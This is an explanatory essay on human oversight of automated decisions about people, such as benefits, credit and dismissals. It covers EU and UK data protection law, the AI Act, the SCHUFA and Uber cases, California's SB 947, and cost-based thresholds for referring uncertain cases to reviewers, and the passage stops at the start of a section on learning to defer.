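# Human intervention in automated decisions about people: when to interrupt, how to train reviewers, and how to learn from failures

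## Automated decisions and the people assigned to check them

An automated decision is a conclusion that software reaches about a person. The software may follow fixed rules, such as stopping a payment when a claimant's income passes a limit, or apply a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Governments use automated decisions to grant and stop benefits and to score people for risk. Companies use them to refuse loans, sort job applications and dismiss workers. The software makes mistakes that can leave someone without an income or a home, so the law often requires that a person be able to step in.

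The provider is the organisation that builds such a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. A welfare agency that builds its own system is both provider and deployer. The deployer assigns a reviewer, who checks the system's outputs and has at least formal power to change them. The affected person is the person the decision is about, who may not know that software had any part in it.

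Much of the practical thinking about reviewers in Europe comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, examines the mistaken assumptions behind many oversight arrangements. EU institutions can assess their own arrangements with the EDPS's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The report sensibly covers systems with and without AI, because a crude rule can stop a payment as effectively as a neural network can.

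### Where the person stands

A decision-support system recommends and a person decides, whereas an automated decision-making system makes the decision itself. The distinction is clear in principle, and much law depends on it, but it can disappear in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool's score. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, and advises deployers to treat a system as if it were fully automated when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

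That advice is prudent, but frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, because a careful officer would also agree often with an accurate tool. The better test is how officers behave when the tool is wrong, and the Durham account gives no figures on that.

A deployer can place the reviewer at different points:

- **Deciding every case.** The software prepares a recommendation, and nothing takes effect until the reviewer has decided. This is decision support, and it costs staff time on every file.
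- **Monitoring and stepping in.** The software decides, and its decisions take effect unless the reviewer intervenes. The reviewer may watch a stream of outputs or receive only the cases that the system holds back.
- **Reviewing after a complaint.** The decision has already taken effect, and a person looks at it because the affected person objected. By then the rent may be overdue, and anyone who does not realise that a mistake has occurred will not complain.

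The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind because a person can still act before the output reaches anyone. It also warns against assuming that a system will hand hard cases to a person on its own. Software can register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody has built a handover mechanism. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should alert a member of staff when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, and hand over the case where necessary.

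An *interruption* is any halt to the automatic course of a decision. A *referral* holds one case for a reviewer to decide before any decision takes effect. In an *override*, a reviewer replaces the system's output in one case. A *suspension* stops the whole system, or one kind of decision it makes, until someone understands the fault. A reviewer who overrides the same error in forty cases helps those forty people, but the fault still affects everyone whose case never reaches a reviewer.

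### A benefits office with 5,000 reviews to spend

Consider a benefits office whose software makes 100,000 payment decisions a year. The office has staff to review 5,000 of them, or one in twenty. Over 250 working days, that is 20 cases a day for the whole team.

The software can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it flags a case it should not have flagged and stops a payment to someone who is entitled to it. In a false negative, it fails to flag a case it should have flagged and pays someone who is not entitled. A false negative can also harm the person who was paid, because an office that discovers an overpayment two years later may demand the money back.

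Suppose, with invented figures, that the year's decisions fall out like this:

| | Software stops the payment | Software pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person is entitled | 2,000 (false positives) | 93,000 | 95,000 |
| Person is not entitled | 4,000 | 1,000 (false negatives) | 5,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |

The software is right 97,000 times, so the office could truthfully claim 97% accuracy. But one in three of the payments it stops was due to someone entitled to it.

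The office can review 5,000 of the 100,000 cases. If it picks them at random, its reviewers will on average see 5% of the errors, or 100 false positives and 50 false negatives. If it picks only from the stopped payments, they will see about 1,667 of the 2,000 false positives and none of the false negatives. Another 1,000 stopped payments will go unreviewed, about 333 of them wrongly stopped. If the office waits for complaints, it will see only the false positives where the person affected has the energy to complain, and almost no false negatives, since few people report being overpaid.

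All of this counts the errors that reach a reviewer, who may not notice them all. There is also a limit to what review can repair. In its checklist, the EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly has a design fault and should not be in production until it is fixed. An office that had to reverse a third of its stopped payments would have such a system, and hiring more reviewers would be a poor remedy.

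### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system does not flag. In the benefits office, a reviewer might open a stopped payment, find the software's reason plausible and move on without looking at the payslips. Diligent, knowledgeable reviewers can do this too. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and both experienced and inexperienced readers were susceptible. Reading scans is different from reviewing benefit claims, but the result suggests that expertise alone does not protect a reviewer from automation bias.

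The problem is older than AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described its causes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She wrote that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often comes with little support. The main tasks are watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when one occurs, and Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people badly placed to do either.

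Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

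Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice, and the takeover is likely to require more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to develop by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

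Bainbridge thought a more serious irony was that an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Where the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster and to more variables than any person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to approve them.

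This applies only partly to a benefits office. A reviewer there can set a claim aside until the next day without causing an accident, so the half-hour limit on attention and the loss of manual skills probably matter less than they do in a reactor control room. The loss of knowledge probably matters more, because reviewers who see only the unusual cases that software could not settle will gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge also advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but benefit software rarely does, since a wrongly stopped payment looks the same on the screen as a rightly stopped one.

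*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument through case studies in three domains and found that the ironies remained after thirty years, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Greater reliability may make one of them more pronounced. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, would need the greatest investment in training people to intervene.

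### The legal duties and their dates

European law addresses human review in two ways. Data protection law restricts decisions that no person has really taken part in. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems and the conditions under which people oversee them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and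 contest the decision.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban in Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Member states seem less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks on the final text are still to come, and Article 22 remains unchanged until they produce a law.

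The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR contained the same ban until 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new framework as more permissive and led by safeguards, and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions. A deployer may now take most significant decisions by software alone, provided that it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include many disability claims. These rules apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a test that ministers can refine by regulation.

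The AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services as examples. Two of the Act's articles directly concern the reviewer.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's published text, requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understance the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any situation. They must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or similar means. The article requires only that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias, which may not prevent it, since a person can know about a bias and still have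 it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

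These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office that installs an AI system in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore have almost four years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it. If its software only follows simple fixed rules, it may fall outside the AI Act and still be subject to the GDPR.

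The two laws also treat human involvement differently. Under Article 22, real human involvement takes a decision out of the ban, which gives a deployer some reason to add a person to the process and assume that is enough. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on the AI Act, as summarised in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

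The law leaves open most of what the benefits office needs to know. Articles 14 and 26 give people the power to override decisions and stop the system, but they set no threshold of uncertainty, impact or observed error at which an interruption must occur. An institution therefore has to decide when a case should wait for a person and when the whole system should stop. Article 26 requires competence and training without specifying what either consists of, so the institution also has to decide how to prepare reviewers who will mostly see the software being right. Some harmful decisions will still get past them, and the institution needs a way to find out when human review should have prevented a harm but didn't, and to decide what to change.

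## When human involvement counts as meaningful

Adding a person to a process takes a decision out of Article 22's ban only if their involvement is meaningful, which means they can influence the outcome and do so. European data protection authorities set out this rule in joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a short guide from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes the key passage. A controller, the organisation responsible for the use of personal data (here usually the deployer), "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

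"Actual influence" has to depend on how the reviewer would respond to a mistake, as with the Durham officers. It can't require that the reviewer changed something, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system will seldom need to. But how a reviewer would respond is much harder to prove than a changed outcome.

### The UK draft criteria

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has published a more detailed test. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, a reviewer should:

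- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The involvement must come before the deployer applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Typing in the data doesn't count, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO also gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The staff's involvement there isn't meaningful, however good the later review is.

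The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and rejects ad hoc spot checks because they would leave some decisions unchecked. The benefits office's staff can review only 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions, so the other 95,000 are solely automated, however careful the reviewers are. Most of those are approvals, but the ICO considers that approving a benefit has a legal effect, as refusing one does. A British office could continue making these decisions under the safeguards described earlier, subject to the tighter limits on sensitive data. An office in the EU would need one of Article 22's exceptions, most plausibly a law that authorises the practice.

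The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents the update as a draft under consultation, so details may differ in the final version. The consultation ran until 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final text was due that summer.

The ICO does not consider a system to be making a decision when it merely applies a rule that a person has already set. In its example, a shop decides which payment cards to accept, and the software accepts or rejects them. That case is harmless, but a rule that stops a claimant's payment whenever recorded income passes a limit looks rather similar, and the recorded income may be wrong. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), expressly covers rule-based algorithms as well as machine learning. The Dutch approach seems safer, since the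 claimant loses the same money whether a fixed rule or a machine-learning model stops the payment.

### What the reviewer has to bring

Legal tests concentrate on what the organisation provides, while *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer et al., 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight that centre on the reviewer. The reviewer needs the power to intervene in the system and its effects, access to relevant information about the situation, freedom to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

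Some people who work close to a decision aren't meaningfully involved in it because they have no power to intervene. In an example from the AEPD, an algorithm predicts a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the prediction goes into a report for the judge who decides on parole. The prison officer who carries out the judge's order can't change the prediction or the order, so the officer adds no human involvement to the decision. A reviewer's lack of information can be harder to notice than a lack of power. A reviewer who sees a risk score of 82 but not the payslips behind it can reverse the decision but has no grounds for doing so.

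Reviewers may lack freedom to act because of workload, instructions or fear of reprisal. The ICO's criteria leave out one condition, fitting intentions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) describes an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers could have training, complete files and formal authority, and so meet most of the ICO's criteria on paper, but still be poor protection for someone with a valid claim. A regulator can hardly inspect intentions directly, but it can look for such instructions and targets.

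### A gate or a switch

Two reviewers with the same powers can have quite different roles in a decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A person has a constitutive role when the process can't produce an effective decision without them. A person has a corrective role when the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

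One design choice can determine whether a reviewer is a gate or a switch. The reviewer is a gate if the software proposes stopping a payment and waits for approval, but a switch if the software will stop the payment on Friday unless somebody cancels the stop first. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if it becomes routine.

The wording of Article 22 seems to require a gate, because it concerns whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Baum and Laux regard this as a corrective role in which the overseer must also be systematically prepared, and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a well-designed switch may protect people better than a gate. Someone who has to approve every case is part of the process and can easily start approving cases without checking them. An overseer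 outside the process keeps more critical distance and can correct individual decisions as well as the software, the screen that reviewers use or the way the office organises their work.

Some invented figures for the benefits office show how this could work. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour, so 5,000 reviews take 2,500 staff hours. If reviewers had to approve all 100,000 decisions in that time, they would have a minute and a half for each. If they caught one error in ten at that speed, they would prevent 200 of the software's 2,000 wrongful payment stops. Suppose instead that the software's decisions took effect after a week unless a reviewer stepped in, and reviewers spent the same hours on 5,000 of the 6,000 proposed stops. They would see about 1,667 of the wrongful stops and, if a proper review catches eight errors in ten, prevent about 1,333.

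But the gain comes from letting staff choose where to look, and the office could get it with a gate too. If it required approval only for the 6,000 stops, each would get 25 minutes, and no payment would stop because a reviewer was off sick. With a switch, a harmful stop takes effect unless someone intervenes. Baum and Laux make a conceptual argument and don't measure how many errors each arrangement catches. They also acknowledge that people monitoring a process from outside must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part, which was Bainbridge's worry. Their case against the perfunctory gate is convincing, but it is less clear that a switch is better than a gate whose reviewers have time to think.

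A reviewer's power to override a system may also be largely formal. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent to the US labour relations board in 2018 about a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore. According to the letter, a system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Both accounts could be accurate if supervisors had that power but seldom used it.

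When one person has to both approve individual decisions and oversee the system, Baum and Laux recommend having a second person review patterns across many decisions and another check compliance with the law. In the benefits office, a team leader who never approves individual stops might notice that a third of them are wrong, which a reviewer working on one file at a time could miss.

### When the score is already the decision

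Organisations often split a decision, with one producing a score and another acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

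The Court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. According to the AEPD's summary of the ruling, this applies when the agency automatically generates a value from personal data and passes it to another organisation, whose decision about the person depends decisively on that value. The German court that referred the case said that an insufficient score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan.

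The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information to do so.

Under the judgment, an earlier step can count as an automated decision even if an employee acts at the end of the process. A loan officer may have full authority to lend to someone with a poor score, but if the score determines the outcome in practice, the agency has already made an automated decision by producing it. The ruling gives some legal weight to the EDPS's advice to treat a system as fully automated when staff rely heavily on it. The court didn't specify how heavy the reliance must be. Reliance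 in "almost every instance" is enough, but a bank that refuses 70% of applicants with poor scores, after reading their files, would be a much harder case.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch regulator fined Uber over a process that had no human reviewer. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers lost their income through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

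The case began when a human rights league took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review in that period. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

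Uber's €824,990,000 penalty is the second-largest under European privacy law, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and that there was no final court decision.

If the findings survive the appeal, they will confirm that regulators can impose very heavy penalties when nobody reviews a decision, but they won't show how much review would have been enough. If an Uber employee had clicked "confirm" on each deactivation without opening the driver's record, the guidelines' rule on fabricated involvement should have led to the same result. Article 22 would probably not have applied if an employee had read the evidence of fraud and heard the driver's account before the suspension. Even if suspected fraud needs an immediate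 response, a temporary suspension costs the driver money, and a review two days later comes too late to make the original decision a human one.

### Corroboration in California

California has tried to describe the reviewer's task in a statute, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. No other US state has such a ban (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

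Under SB 947, an employer may still rely primarily on an automated decision system (ADS) if a person corroborates the decision. The employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other supporting information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The reviewer may therefore check the output against only the system's own data.

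Lawmakers had considered a stronger version. The June bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and covered independent contractors and account deactivation. The revisions shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to deactivation, although one remains in the enforcement section. The final law would probably not help an Uber driver who works as a contractor.

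A reviewer who checks an algorithm's output against the algorithm's own data may or may not be making a decision, depending on what the data contains. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the worker had been at the dentist. A reviewer who checks the clock records will confirm that the worker was late without learning why. The check can catch a faulty calculation but not a faulty clock or a missing explanation, and the reviewer still hasn't decided whether the lateness justifies a penalty.

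However, the raw data can be much richer than the output. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a company whose delivery-van cameras wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them. A reviewer who watched that footage would be using the system's own data and would see the mistake at once. The requirement might therefore work tolerably well for video but badly for a timestamp. A more useful rule would require reviewers to look at something that could have shown the output to be wrong.

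The European guidelines expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) warns that a decision may still be solely automated if the reviewer is not free to judge whether other information matters. California's privacy agency has a stricter test than SB 947, according to a letter opposing the bill from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group. Under the agency's regulations, a reviewer must analyse both the output and other relevant information, know how to interpret the output, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with these regulations from 1 January 2027. For firms under both regimes, the same check could then satisfy SB 947 without counting as human involvement under the privacy rules.

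The ICO is nearer to SB 947 on this point. Its example of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The example doesn't mention asking the employee for a reason, so it is a weak illustration of an otherwise demanding test, unless the manager is also free to ask.

### Token compliance

Under all these tests, a deployer benefits from having a reviewer, and a token reviewer costs less than a real one. Levitina calls this danger "compliance washing" in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024). A deployer that claims human involvement may also conclude that it doesn't have to tell people about the automation. The people affected then have no reason to suspect a token review, so the regulator may never receive a complaint.

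In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) refers to "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". According to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, commenters warned California's privacy agency while it was writing its regulations that employers could rely heavily on software and keep a nominal reviewer, but the agency declined to widen its rules. The Alliance argues that the agency's test already excludes rubber-stamp review. It also objects that SB 947 never defines when reliance becomes "primary", which leaves employers some room to deny that the duty to corroborate applies.

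The best answer to the objection is that somebody can audit the reviews. The ICO tells deployers to record how the person took part in each decision, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises Californian employers to document their human reviews. SB 947 gives them a reason to, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, which may not deter a large company.

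A useful record would show which documents the reviewer opened, whether they opened them before or after the decision took effect, and why they agreed or disagreed with it. Reviewers can also fill in records mechanically, as Bainbridge described operators doing with their logs. Levitina argues for continuously assessing how well human control works, including how well the reviewers perform.

The benefits office could do this by sampling. One in three of the payments its software stops is stopped by mistake. Suppose reviewers examine every stop, and an independent team later reworks 300 of those they confirmed, using the full file and a call to the claimant. If the team finds about 100 mistakes, the error rate is unchanged and the reviewers have contributed nothing, whatever the log records. If the reviewers had caught eight in ten wrongful stops and left the correct ones alone, the team would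 find about 27.

That audit needs a right answer to compare against. Questions about benefit entitlement usually have one, but a dismissal for poor performance often doesn't, because two sensible managers can disagree about the same file. In employment cases, an auditor will have to rely more on what the reviewer looked at and whether the worker had a chance to explain.

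## Uncertainty as a reason to interrupt

An audit finds wrong decisions after the office has made them. To hold a case before the decision takes effect, the office needs some sign that this decision, out of the year's 100,000, may be wrong. Uncertainty could be that sign, and the EDPS recommends that systems give reviewers a confidence score. However, a confidence score doesn't reflect every kind of doubt about a decision, and a reviewer can resolve only some kinds.

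### Where the doubt comes from

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the events themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned. Suppose the office wants to predict whether a claimant will find work within six months. Two people with identical files may fare differently, and a good model will give both a probability near 50%. Referring their cases to a reviewer does little good, because the reviewer can't predict the outcome any better than the model can. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about loan defaults and reoffending.

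A model can also be stuck at 50% for a reason that is easier to fix. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that the data may lack a feature that would settle the matter. More training examples won't help, but a reviewer might, for example by asking for a missing doctor's letter. Referring a case scored at 50% can therefore be pointless or very useful, and the office can't tell which from the score alone.

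A case may also be unlike anything in the training data. A model trained on employees' payslips may give a confident answer about a fisherman who is paid in shares of the catch, because no training example contradicted it. A separate filter can detect such cases by measuring their distance from the training examples before the model makes any prediction, as Hendrickx and colleagues describe. Reviewers should be worth their cost here, provided they know something relevant that the training data lacks, such as how fishermen are paid.

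Conflicting or missing records are easier to detect. A check that compares two fields will find them, even in rule-based software. A language model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was mildly underconfident overall. But when signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression conflicted, it was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials is very few, but the model was overconfident when the evidence conflicted, which is when a benefits office would most need a warning.

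Disagreement between two models is another sign of uncertainty. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this signal on passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court had cited it for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar wrong one, so that the correct answer was "none of these". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, that fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. On one of the altered questions, all six language models Demir tested chose the same wrong holding.

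Doubt about what the law requires is probably the hardest kind to detect. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the old puzzle of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park. A judge who asks a language model such a question has already assumed that the question has one correct answer. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model confidently answers one reading of an ambiguous question and overlooks the others.

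In the benefits office, the disputed question might be whether a lodger who shares meals with a claimant counts as a partner. If past officials always decided that they did, a model trained on those decisions will classify such lodgers as partners with high confidence, and its score won't reflect the possibility that a court might disagree. Lawyers therefore have to list the disputed terms so that the software can hold any case that depends on one. It's better for a legal team to settle each question once, because twenty different reviewers would give inconsistent answers.

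### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the software has probability *e* of being wrong about a case, a wrong decision costs *C*, and a review costs *r*. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let *h* be the probability that the outcome is still wrong after review.

If the office lets the decision stand, its expected cost is *eC*. If it refers the case, it pays *r* and still faces an expected cost of *hC*. It should therefore refer the case when *eC* > *r* + *hC*. Dividing by *C* gives the rule:

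***e* > *r*/*C* + *h***

With a review that costs €40, the threshold works out like this:

| Cost of a wrong decision (*C*) | Chance of error after review (*h*) | Refer when *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 3% | 2% + 3% = 5% |
| €400 | 3% | 10% + 3% = 13% |
| €2,000 | 10% | 2% + 10% = 12% |

The last row has the same stakes as the first but worse reviewers, which more than doubles the threshold. *C* should include the harm to the claimant as well as the office's own costs, although some of that harm is hard to measure in euros.

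The rule also explains why the unpredictable job search isn't worth referring. If the software and the reviewer are both wrong 40% of the time, *e* equals *h*, and no value of *C* is high enough to justify the review.

A fixed *h* suits a reviewer who decides the case afresh, but many reviewers start from the software's answer and look for mistakes in it. If they catch eight errors in ten and never spoil a correct answer, *h* is a fifth of *e*, and the office should refer when *e* exceeds *r*/(0.8*C*), or 2.5% with *C* at €2,000. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers never spoil a correct answer, so the office would have to measure how often they do, as well as how often they correct wrong ones.

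The idea goes back at least to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, where a pattern-recognition system can reject an input instead of making a decision. In the cost model that *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes to Chow, a rejection has a fixed cost, and the system should reject whenever the expected cost of answering is higher. This is the referral rule with *h* set to zero. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models that can pass a task to a person. The model should act only if the probability of being right is at least 1 − *r*/*C*.

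For the benefits office, that would mean referring every case with more than a 2% chance of error, instead of 5%. Reviewers would get the added cases, those with a 2% to 5% chance of error, wrong too often to justify the expense. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in businesses, similarly notes that reporting a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases.

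Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate, without checking any answers. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 6% to 5% sends 1,000 more cases to reviewers. The software had a 5% to 6% chance of being wrong on each of them, so it now makes about 55 fewer errors. This calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate, and often they aren't.

### More referrals than reviewers

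In the benefits office, about one in three stopped payments is wrong, and about one in a hundred approvals. If the office knew nothing more, a 5% threshold would send all 6,000 stops to reviewers, who have time for 5,000. Estimates for individual cases can make the overflow worse. Suppose they look like this, with invented figures that add up to the same totals as before:

| | Cases | Chance of error | Errors |
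|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, very doubtful | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Stops, doubtful | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Stops, fairly safe | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Approvals, doubtful | 4,000 | 8% | 320 |
| Approvals, safe | 90,000 | under 1% | 680 |

Now 10,000 cases are above the threshold, twice as many as the reviewers can handle. Of the cases they review, 3% still end with a wrong decision. If they take cases in order of arrival, they will see about 1,160 errors and prevent about 1,010. Taking the most doubtful cases first raises those numbers to 1,900 and 1,750.

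Working in order of arrival also causes delays. A referral puts the case on hold, so the backlog would grow by 5,000 a year, and a claimant referred at the end of the first year would wait another year for an answer. Depending on what the office does in the meantime, that person either goes without money or builds up a debt.

Taking the most doubtful cases first raises the threshold for review to somewhere between a 10% and 20% chance of error. Reviewing a stop with a 10% chance of error costs €40 and prevents an expected €140 of harm. On these figures the office should hire more reviewers. Until it does, it should at least know how much harm the skipped reviews would have prevented.

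When the stakes differ, the office should also rank cases by (*e* − *h*)*C*, the harm that a review can be expected to prevent, rather than by uncertainty alone. If a wrong approval costs only €400, its threshold is 13%, and the 4,000 doubtful approvals drop out of the queue. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "bounded-abstention" formulation of the problem that starts from capacity. The user fixes the share of cases that the system must decide by itself, which would be 95% for this office.

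### Learning to defer

So far *h* has been the same for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than at others. In learning to defer, developers train a model to predict when the human will do better than the software. In outline:

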